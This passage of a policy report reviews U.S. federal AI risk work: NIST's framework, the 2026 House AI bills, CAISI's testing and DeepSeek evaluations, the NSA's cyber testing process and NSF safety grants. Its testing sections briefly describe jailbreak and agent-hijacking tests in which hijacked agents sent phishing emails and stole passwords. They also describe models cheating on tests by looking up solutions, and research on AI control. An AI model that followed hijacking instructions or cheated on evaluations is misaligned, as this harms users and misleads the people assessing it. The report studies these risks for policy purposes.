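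This work is mostly risk assessment, but better statistics improve any test. A developer could use the same methods to check whether a new model is really better at mathematics, so the general guidance on benchmarks counts as "both".

### Does anyone use the framework, and does it help?

NIST has posted accounts from organizations that use the framework, including the city of San José, California, and the software company Workday. These accounts partly meet Congress's demand for case studies, but they come from organizations that chose to participate, so they cannot show how widely the framework is used. The Act does not require NIST to count users or check whether they have fewer failures.

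Evidence that the framework reduces harm is even weaker. No published study seems to have tracked similar AI systems in organizations that adopted the framework and organizations that did not, and compared the errors, complaints or injuries. Such a study would be difficult to do well because careful organizations are probably more likely to adopt the framework and would have had fewer failures anyway. For now, the case for the framework rests on the plausible idea that people who look for problems find more of them.

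Critics object that companies can ignore a voluntary framework, and that it is hard to detect when a company falsely claims to follow it. The first objection has weakened because states have begun to give the framework legal weight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* reports that a Texas law gives developers and users of AI a legal defense if they comply with NIST's framework or another recognized one. California requires developers of the most advanced models to disclose whether and how far they follow national and international standards, and New York takes a similar approach. Montana requires a risk management framework that considers outside standards when AI helps run critical infrastructure.

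Some state laws refer to NIST's AI risk management framework, which gives companies a reason to follow it. A draft U.S. House bill, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development. If Congress overrode the state laws that refer to the framework, companies would have less reason to follow it, unless federal law gave them a new one.

The second part of the objection is harder to answer. The two banks could both claim to follow the framework, and a Texas court would have to decide what compliance means for a document with no pass mark. Supporters can reply that a single numerical limit would make little sense for loan scoring, medical scans and chatbots, and that an auditor can still check whether a bank ran its tests and acted on them. That is a fair defense of the framework as a guide to good practice, but it does not make the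 framework a safety standard, because an organization could document every step and still release a harmful system.

### The bills of June 2026

On June 25, 2026, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology approved ten bills on AI and data centers, seven of which would give NIST work. One of the seven concerns CAISI. The committee unanimously approved three others, on model documentation, the origin of digital content and AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

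**Model documentation (H.R. 6461).** The READ AI Models Act would have NIST run a pilot program to create a standard template for describing AI models. The 2021 law already allows NIST to work on model documentation, and the bill would require that work, but only if Congress provides money. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6461* (2026), the template "may" include a model's name, developer, languages and results on tests for unlawful bias or risks to public safety. It may also include the model's specification, which the bill defines to include hidden instructions given to a chatbot and guidance for the people who rate its answers during training.

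NIST would have to take public comments for at least 60 days. Within a year of starting, it would have to publish the template and report to Congress on whether the pilot worked. A template with safety results would be a tool for assessing risk, but NIST could leave those results out of the template, and developers could decline to fill them in.

**The origin of digital content (H.R. 8893).** The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act would require NIST to support research and testing for tools that detect AI-generated content and trace where content came from. This is mitigation, like the work under the 2020 deepfake law. NIST would have to prioritize text, audio and video, including live audio and video.

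As introduced, the U.S. Congress' *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* required NIST to set up task forces on technical standards within 90 days. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8893* (2026) weakened this requirement to "may", and would bar NIST from moving money from its other programs to pay for the task forces.

The substitute would also repeal the section of the 2020 law that contains NIST's research duty, which has no end date. The new duty would be broader and more current, but it would last only about six years, until December 31, 2032. NIST would then have no such duty unless Congress renewed it.

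**AI flaws (H.R. 9333).** The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would require NIST to run a program for people to voluntarily report flaws in AI systems. The sponsors present it as an extension of NIST's existing work. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, cites the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's widely used catalog of software security weaknesses.

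Ordinary software flaws are often specific errors in code, but an AI system may misbehave without any identifiable bug. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) therefore defines a flaw as conditions or behaviors that allow a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition doesn't require harm or malice. If a chatbot explained to a tester how to make a nerve agent, its behavior would count as a flaw even if the tester deleted the answer.

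The bill would require NIST to bring experts together to agree on definitions and ways of ranking flaws. NIST would also have to build a national database or adapt an existing one, either itself or through a university or research institution. For incidents, it would only have to convene people to consider a tracking process and assess whether that process would be worth the cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years. The program is risk assessment, and the bill authorizes no money for it.

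A voluntary database would miss flaws that developers choose not to report, so a rise in reports could mean that systems are getting worse or that companies are being more honest. The database could still help developers avoid one another's mistakes, as the existing one does for software.

H.R. 9341 would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for preparing federal data to train AI models, which counts as capability research. H.R. 9372 concerns the energy and water use of data centers, so it falls outside the sorting rule, which covers work that measures how AI systems fail or makes them more capable. H.R. 9334 would mainly have NSF pay to train people, but it would also have NIST describe the tasks and skills that AI jobs require.

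None of the AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). McDaniel (2026) reported the next day, in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, that the House had left until after the November elections. The NIST bills appear not to have received a floor vote by early December, and they will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first.

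Unanimous support in committee did not get an earlier bill by Ross, on the same subject as H.R. 9333, through the House. LegiList's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) shows that the committee approved that bill, H.R. 9720, by voice vote on September 25, 2024, five days after she introduced it, and that the House took no further action before that Congress ended.

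## The federal center that tests advanced models

CAISI tests more advanced AI models than any other civilian federal office, but no law creates it or lists its duties. One of the bills the House Science Committee approved in June 2026 would change that.

### Origins and legal basis

The Commerce Department announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and placed it inside NIST. The institute signed its first access agreements with AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It continued after the order was revoked in January 2025 because NIST had statutory authority for the work that didn't depend on the order. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST's list of the center's work.

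The center received its third name after the September 2026 order on "super intelligence". Its NIST web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most of its published evaluations still use the name CAISI.

The center does nearly all its work under optional powers in NIST's AI statute, such as conducting measurement research and signing cooperative research agreements. A commerce secretary could therefore close the center without breaking the law, as long as NIST kept up its mandatory work. In 2024, committees in both chambers approved bills to write the institute into law, but neither bill passed.

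### The tasks before and after June 2025

In 2023, the Commerce Department announced that the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test for new risks and known harms. The institute later added agreements with companies and a network of similar institutes abroad. The table compares this work with the six tasks on the center's current page.

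| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and standards | Safety, security and testing | Security; help for industry with voluntary standards |
| American models | Voluntary testing before and after release | The same, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed |
| Known harms to the public | Test environments for studying them | Not listed |
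| Foreign models | No separate task | Tests for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence |
| International competition | No separate task | Comparison of U.S. and foreign systems and their adoption |
| Other federal agencies | Joint work on national security tests | The same, with the intelligence agencies named |
| Other countries | A network of safety institutes | Opposition to "burdensome" foreign rules; U.S. dominance of standards |

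Under the sorting rule, the center lost one mitigation task, authenticating content, and one assessment task, covering known harms. It gained an assessment task covering flaws in foreign models. Comparing national capabilities and conducting diplomacy count as neither risk research nor capability research. NIST's own research duty under the 2020 deepfake law did not change.

The examples of demonstrable risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A model escaping human control is not listed, though the wording could cover it if someone can demonstrate the danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy from safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks.

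In a March 2026 slide presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center: the spread of AI through the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. Only the last two clearly involve risk research.

### How the center tests a model

The center needs a company's permission to test a model before release. Its 2024 agreements gave NIST access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. In 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the new agreements cover testing before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. NIST renegotiated the older agreements to fit directives from the commerce secretary.

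The center can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer, because the developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. The center can run open-weight models on rented processors without sending its test questions to the developer.

Some tests consist of questions with known answers. Others give the model tools and a task, such as breaking into a practice computer, and let it work in steps until it succeeds or reaches a fixed limit on text. A higher limit usually lets the model solve more tasks. Models in these tests can also cheat, for instance by looking up a published solution instead of finding the security flaw themselves. The center has written about this problem on its research blog.

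Security tests measure how easily a model can be manipulated. In a jailbreak test, the evaluator disguises a harmful request to try to get past the model's training to refuse it. A hijacking test checks whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads.

None of these tests directly measures whether a model helps a person do harm. Researchers measure that with an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others attempt it without. On November 24, 2026, the center released draft guidance on such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and will take comments until February 22, 2027.

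A simple example shows why good uplift studies are expensive. Suppose 18 of 50 people succeed with a chatbot's help and 12 of 50 succeed without it. The estimated uplift is 12 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 50 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 50) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −6 to 30. The chatbot might help a great deal or not at all. Quadrupling the number of participants would only halve the interval.

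Readers can learn more from the center about how Chinese models fail than about how American ones do, because what it publishes depends largely on whose model it tested. The Congressional Research Service observed that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. Before the renaming, the institute and its British counterpart did publish joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, most of the model evaluations on NIST's list have concerned Chinese models, with three reports on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI models followed by two on GLM models from Z.ai.

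The center also agreed with the General Services Administration, which runs much of federal purchasing, to support evaluations for USAi, a government AI platform. This work does not lead to a public score.

### DeepSeek in 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan asked for the center's first large comparison of Chinese and American models, which came out on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, including private tests that the center built with universities and other agencies.

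The security results are the most relevant to risk. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to follow hijacking instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

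These figures are good evidence that the models, as supplied, were easier to misuse. They are weaker evidence of how much harm the models do in use, because a company can add its own filters. A ratio such as 12 to 1 is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could mean 12% of attempts against 1%, or 96% against 8%.

Much of the evaluation measured things other than danger, including performance, price, downloads and how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. The center found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Lutnick presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". His department ran the tests and also promotes American exports, so it had an interest in that result. That interest would not easily explain the large jailbreak gap, but it could have affected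 which comparisons the center made.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), released on May 1, has a clearer design and a narrower subject. The center tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains: cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. To check its setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's own published score on one science test.

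It then combined the scores with a method adapted from school examinations, item response theory. The method treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If model *i* has capability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The center fitted the capabilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best matched the results, giving each domain equal weight. It then converted the capabilities to a scale on which each 200-point increase triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap implies that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

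The center concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months.

Most of the gap comes from three benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges, 34 on a test of rewriting programs in another language, and 33 on abstract puzzles. It trailed by no more than seven points on the other six, and tied on one mathematics test. The center built the hacking and programming tests itself, and the programming test and the puzzles were not public.

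Two explanations are plausible. DeepSeek may have trained on material resembling the public tests, which would inflate its scores on those tests. Or the model may be nearly as good at answering questions but much worse at long tasks with tools and at unfamiliar puzzles. Both could be true, and the evaluation does not distinguish between them. Outsiders cannot rerun the programming test, and the center estimated DeepSeek V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

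The eight-month lag also depends on the weight given to each domain. Each counts for a fifth of the total, even though abstract reasoning has one benchmark and mathematics has three. More weight on mathematics would shorten the lag. The center gave margins of error for the capability scores but not for the lag.

On price, the result of 2025 had reversed. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks.

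Only the hacking challenges relate directly to harm. The eight-month lag could still help forecast risk. If an American model shows a dangerous skill, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify may have it eight months later. The center did not make that forecast, so its evaluation mostly measures competition. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* is similar. In November 2025, it found that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable from China at its release but still behind the leading American models.

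### Executive Order 14409 and the National Security Agency

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 created a second federal testing process. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities within 60 days. The director of the NSA, the Defense Department's code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, makes the main decision in the process by determining which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

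Developers can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The process is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

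The White House order does not name CAISI. It lists NIST's director among the officials to consult about the process as a whole, but not among those the NSA must consult before designating a model.

The White House met its August 1 deadline for a framework for testing AI models but kept the framework secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

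That secrecy makes the process hard to judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the NSA's assessments and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Secrecy does serve a purpose, because attackers could learn from a public hacking benchmark. The proposal would keep the benchmark classified and add a second set of experts with security clearances.

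The Congressional Research Service raised two practical problems: developers can decline to take part, and it is unclear who will pay for the new work because the order relies on existing appropriations.

CAISI kept responsibility for everything outside that process, including unclassified cyber tests, foreign models and research on test methods. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so the center still handles biological and chemical risks through its agreements with companies. The agencies also cooperate, and in October 2026 CAISI, CISA and the NSA (2026) published joint advice on preparing for AI-related incidents. But the center can no longer claim to be the place where the government decides whether a new American model is dangerous, at least for hacking.

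### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would give the center a basis in law. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. Its stated purpose is to ensure "continued United States leadership" in AI research, development and evaluation.

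The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text prepared for the committee vote, would require the commerce secretary to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST within 60 days. The acronym would stay the same. The entry for the law's table of contents still reads "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", apparently an oversight.

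The director would have to:

- evaluate and improve defenses against attacks such as jailbreaks, tampering, data leaks and the theft of models;
- set up a process for voluntary agreements to test systems for risks to national or economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- evaluate American systems and those from foreign adversaries;
- support voluntary standards for testing, security and reliability, and assess whether companies adopt them;
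- compare American and foreign capabilities.

The first two duties are risk research, while the comparison is mostly about competition. The duty on standards is mixed because it also covers reliability and interpretability. The word "safety" does not appear in the text.

The bill would require the center to do measurement research on the capabilities and limitations of AI systems over time, which the 2021 law leaves optional. This less prominent clause would change the law more than the name does. The bill does not specify how much of this research should concern limitations, so a center that mainly tracked rising capability could comply.

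The bill would let the center decide which systems its testing duties cover, so a narrow definition would reduce those duties. Within 180 days, the center would have to publish a definition of a "covered artificial intelligence system", based on characteristics and capabilities that affect national or economic security, and it could update the definition later.

The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. Information from a company would be exempt from public records requests, and the center could release it only with the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The center would get no power to make or enforce rules.

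The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in all. For fiscal year 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center. The section would expire five years after enactment. If it became law in December 2026, the center's statute would lapse in December 2031, about nine months before the authorized funding ended.

Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He acknowledged nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin supported the increase and suggested the center might need even more, but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

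Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on expert staff. The bill would let the secretary hire technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary, but it would allow no more than 15 appointments "under this subsection". The same subsection also covers appointments of the center's ordinary employees. The committee evidently meant to limit only the experts, but a strict reader could apply the limit to the whole staff.

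### The Obernolte–Trahan draft and the next Congress

Obernolte was also working with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much larger proposal. They released it on June 4, 2026, as a 269-page discussion draft titled the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would write CAISI into law and also impose duties on companies, which H.R. 9363 does not do.

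A bipartisan AI draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The frameworks would also cover models that circumvent human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

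In exchange, the draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This made it far more controversial than H.R. 9363. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the override a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought the protections too weak to justify overriding the states. Putting the center in this package would make its future depend on that dispute, but it would also give the center's tests a role in a system of enforceable duties, which H.R. 9363 does not.

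The Senate does not appear to have advanced a matching bill for the center. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead place an evaluation program in DOE. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported.

H.R. 9363 had seven cosponsors, five Republicans and two Democrats, and no recorded action after June 25, according to AIP's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Like the committee's other AI bills, it will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first. The Obernolte–Trahan text seems to have remained a discussion draft. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so they will decide which proposals get hearings in 2027. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, has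 asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). A new bill could reuse H.R. 9363's text but would need another committee vote.

### Should the center have a statute?

Supporters of a statute can point out that within three years the center had three names, lost several tasks and had to renegotiate its agreements to suit a new secretary. A company deciding whether to share an unreleased model, or a researcher deciding whether to join, would reasonably want to know that the center will exist in two years. A law would provide that assurance for a while, but it would not guarantee funding and would expire after five years. The expiry would at least force a later Congress to review the center's record.

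Special pay authority would help the center compete for people who can design a good hijacking test or uplift study, since they can earn far more at an AI company. But the argument about staff is weaker for this bill, because fifteen experts would have to cover cyber, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, foreign models, standards and measurement research. The center could borrow specialists from other agencies, as the bill anticipates, if those agencies can spare them.

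Independence is harder to provide. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rest on tests that companies run themselves or commission from firms they choose. A federal center has the advantage of not depending on those companies for money, but it does depend on the administration. Under H.R. 9363, the commerce secretary would still appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The secretary could no longer abolish the center or drop its listed duties, but could probably still keep an embarrassing evaluation from the public. Requiring the center to publish at least a summary of each evaluation would make it more independent than the bill's present text does.

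The bill assigns subjects to the center and leaves it to define an advanced system and choose its methods, both of which it could revise as models change. Opponents can argue that it is too early to put the center's work into law, because the guidance on uplift studies is still a draft, the definition of an advanced system keeps changing, and even the bill's sponsor could not say what the center should cost. These are good reasons to keep particular tests out of the statute, as the bill does.

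A second objection is that voluntary testing may not stay voluntary. A company that sells to the government may feel unable to refuse the government's testers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has also acted outside the testing program, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The bill addresses this concern by denying the center regulatory power and limiting what governments can do with information that companies share. The drawback is that if a company showed the center that its model could help someone make a pathogen, a regulator could not use that disclosure to restrict the model and would have to find the evidence some other way.

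The objection about overlap has become more serious since June. The NSA now runs the classified cyber tests, and a statute for CAISI could leave two agencies asking the same company for access to the same model. Supporters can reply that the NSA's process does not cover biological or chemical risks and that its results are secret, while CAISI can publish methods that universities and companies can check. That is a sound reason to have both, but H.R. 9363 would blur the division between them by letting CAISI run classified evaluations too. The director would have to consult the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, but the bill's only clause against duplication concerns NIST's own AI work. An amendment could assign classified cyber tests to the NSA and let CAISI lead on the rest, with the two agencies making a single request for access.

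## The National Science Foundation: grants, institutes and shared computing

CAISI tests models with its own staff, while NSF mostly pays university researchers to do the work. NSF's duties on AI are broader than NIST's. Congress told the agency to fund AI research and let its officials and the scientists who advise them make nearly every decision about which research to support.

### NSF's duties, clause by clause

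Most of NSF's AI duties are in two sections of the National AI Initiative Act: 15 U.S.C. 9451, on research and education, and 9431, on AI institutes. The table applies the sorting rule to the text in the U.S. Code and omits administrative clauses, such as one on data-sharing advice for grantees.

| Clause | Mandatory? | What NSF is to fund or do | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9451(b)(1) | Yes | Research on AI systems and related areas | Depends on the subject NSF picks |
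| 9451(b)(1) | Yes | Research that contributes to trustworthy AI | Depends on the awards |
| 9451(b)(1) | Yes | Uses of AI in science and on social problems | Capability |
| 9451(b)(4) | Yes | Adequate access to computing and other infrastructure | None |
| 9451(d)(2) | Yes | A report on options for ethics statements | None |
| 9451(e) | Yes | AI education, including awareness of its risks | None |
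| 9451(e)(2)(B) | Yes | Technology ethics fellowships for faculty in law, ethics and social science | Assessment, where the projects study harm from AI |
| 9451(f) | Yes, through 2025 | Fast grants, with AI as the first topic | Depends on the subject NSF picks |
| 9431(b)(2) | If Congress provides money | Institutes for one sector, such as health or agriculture | Capability, plus a required component on risk |
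| 9431(b)(2) | If Congress provides money | Institutes for a general challenge, such as trustworthiness | Depends on the challenge |
| 9431(b)(3) | No | Testbeds at the institutes for evaluating systems before use | Assessment |
| 9431(b)(3) | No | Data sets at the institutes for training and testing | Capability |

The clause on trustworthy AI contains NSF's main research duty related to risk, but it gives no examples. The parallel clause for the Department of Energy lists explainability, bias, and safety and robustness. Congress authorized about $4.8 billion over five years for the section on NSF research and education and reserved none of it for trustworthy AI.

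An earlier version of the law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, introduced that March, listed ten research areas that NSF "may" fund. Six were capability research, including machine learning, the hardware to speed it up, and uses of AI in science. The other four mostly concerned risk: trustworthy AI, privacy and security, the effects of AI on society, and forecasts of what AI will be able to do and what it will change. The final law kept only trustworthy AI and the uses of AI in science and society. The list was optional, so NSF lost no duty, but Congress dropped its only explicit suggestion that NSF fund forecasting.

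The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 established NSF's technology directorate in law and named AI among ten technologies for it to advance. Its AI work is capability research, because the directorate's purpose is to get new technology into use.

### The ethics statement

The House bill would have required, within 18 months, an ethics statement with every proposal to NSF, on any subject. Applicants could have described foreseeable risks to society, including misuse of the results by others, and a plan to reduce those risks. The director would have had to consider the statement but could have decided how much weight to give it.

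The 2021 law dropped this requirement and only had NSF report to Congress on "options for requiring" such a statement, within six months of a National Academies study on the governance of computing research. The law's opinion clause used stronger language than the bill's, referring to the ethical and safety "risks" of new research instead of its "implications".

The 2022 act came closer to the original idea. Its section on research ethics directed NSF to revise its proposal instructions within two years so that applicants address ethical and societal considerations. It again let the director decide how much weight to give those considerations. The section covers all NSF research, so AI projects get no special scrutiny.

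Such a statement could fill a gap in NSF's ordinary review criteria. Reviewers judge a proposal's intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", which NSF defines as its potential to benefit society. An applicant could address broader impacts by describing the benefits and ignoring possible misuse. The argument against a statement is that basic research can be many years away from any product, so applicants would have to guess at its harms, and many would probably paste the same paragraph into every proposal. A statement would be most useful for research that could lead directly to harm, such as a project that builds better hacking agents.

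### From statute to grant: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF carries out a broad duty by funding specific projects, which it selects through competition. It publishes a call for proposals, known as a solicitation, and researchers apply through universities or nonprofits. Outside experts review the proposals, and NSF officials choose the winners. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, probably NSF's clearest program on AI risk, followed this process.

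NSF posted the *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* solicitation on February 27, 2023, with deadlines that May and in January 2024. It offered $20 million in total. In each round, NSF planned to award up to five grants of up to $800,000 and up to four of up to $1.5 million.

Two private funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, were partners in the program. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for it, about a quarter of the budget, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. According to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, the call for proposals followed a year of negotiation and could not have happened without Open Philanthropy's support. By then, NSF had been required by statute to fund research on trustworthy AI for two years, a duty that allowed the program but evidently did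 not produce it.

A learning-enabled system has at least one component trained on data, such as the part of a self-driving car that recognizes pedestrians. NSF wanted research on both obvious failures, such as crashes, and silent ones. Its examples of silent failure were unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions and "competently achieving unintended objectives". The second is close to what AI safety researchers mean by misalignment.

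NSF's exclusions were unusually strict. It would not consider projects that would improve safety mainly as a "downstream effect" of better general performance, such as higher accuracy on standard tasks. Ren and colleagues proposed much the same test a year later in their work on safetywashing. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so a project on stopping chatbot jailbreaks would not have qualified.

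Proposals were limited to 15 pages and had to include four labeled sections. NSF returned any proposal without them. Suppose a team wanted to build a monitor that stops a delivery robot when its camera meets something unfamiliar. Under "Components", the team would describe the camera software and explain why the robot needs it. Under "Rationale", it would define safety for the whole robot in plain language, such as almost never hitting a person. Under "Safety Plan", it would list the conditions in which the safety guarantee holds, such as dry pavements and speeds below 10 miles an hour, and explain how to check the guarantee. "Validation" would cover simulations and prototypes. Teams asking for a larger grant also had to experiment on an actual system.

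The stated conditions matter because most evidence of safety is statistical. If the robot completes *n* independent test runs without hitting anyone, the largest collision rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 3,000 runs without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as one collision in 1,000 runs. That limit applies only to conditions like those in the tests, so it would be of little use on an icy street.

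**Merit review.** An NSF program officer usually sends each proposal to three to ten outside experts. For this program, the reviewers judged the four sections as well as intellectual merit and broader impacts. The program officer then recommends a decision to a division director, and a grants officer checks the finances and commits the money. NSF aims to tell applicants the outcome within six months. The private partners influenced the program's topic, and they could watch the review process and read the reviews without the reviewers' names. Only NSF could choose the winners, and the partners' employees could not join any proposal.

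In the first round, NSF funded 11 projects, two more than it had planned, for $10.9 million. Two dealt mainly with generative AI. One, at Harvard, was to develop checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT. The other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, was to develop algorithms for testing whether AI programs that generate sequences stay within safety limits. Most of the rest concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines. For example, a University of Virginia team planned to test self-driving software in rare but realistic scenarios until it failed, then fix the fault.

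Nearly all of this is risk assessment or mitigation. The exceptions show that the classes are hard to separate, even in a program designed to do so. One project, at the University of Illinois and the University of South Carolina, was to let autonomous systems adapt to unexpected obstacles. That ability makes a robot safer and more useful, so the work counts as "both".

Grantees met in Philadelphia in February 2025 at a workshop organized by Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) sets out a research agenda but does not review individual projects' findings. The participants agreed that no single definition of safety fits every system. For example, water spilled by a robot is a nuisance in a laboratory but could cause a serious injury in the home of someone who needs care.

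They also acknowledged the limits of their methods. Testing is practical but proves nothing about cases outside the tests. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a specification, gives guarantees but does not scale well to large models. It also needs a specification written as mathematics, and nobody has one for "gives sound medical advice". Monitoring can track a system in use, but often there is no correct answer to compare its output with.

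NSF's test of the program's success was whether developers could explain why their systems are safe and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. No public evaluation seems to have applied this test. Some of the work is very recent. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* ran until November 2026. It awarded Augusta University $270,913 for methods that the university would test on small self-driving cars.

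### After the program closed

NSF now lists *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* as archived. Its last grant round was in January 2024, and larger grants from that round could run until about 2028. The workshop participants argued for a new program. They wrote that companies have trouble making money from safety, so it gets less attention in industry and suits publicly funded university research.

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a joint program with NSF announced on June 1, covers some of the same subjects. CAISI helped to develop it. NSF's *AI Forge* lists its subjects as interpretability, adversarial robustness and AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it works against its operators. Control and adversarial robustness count as mitigation, and interpretability counts as "both". The program supports researchers who study attacks, whom NSF had excluded in 2023.

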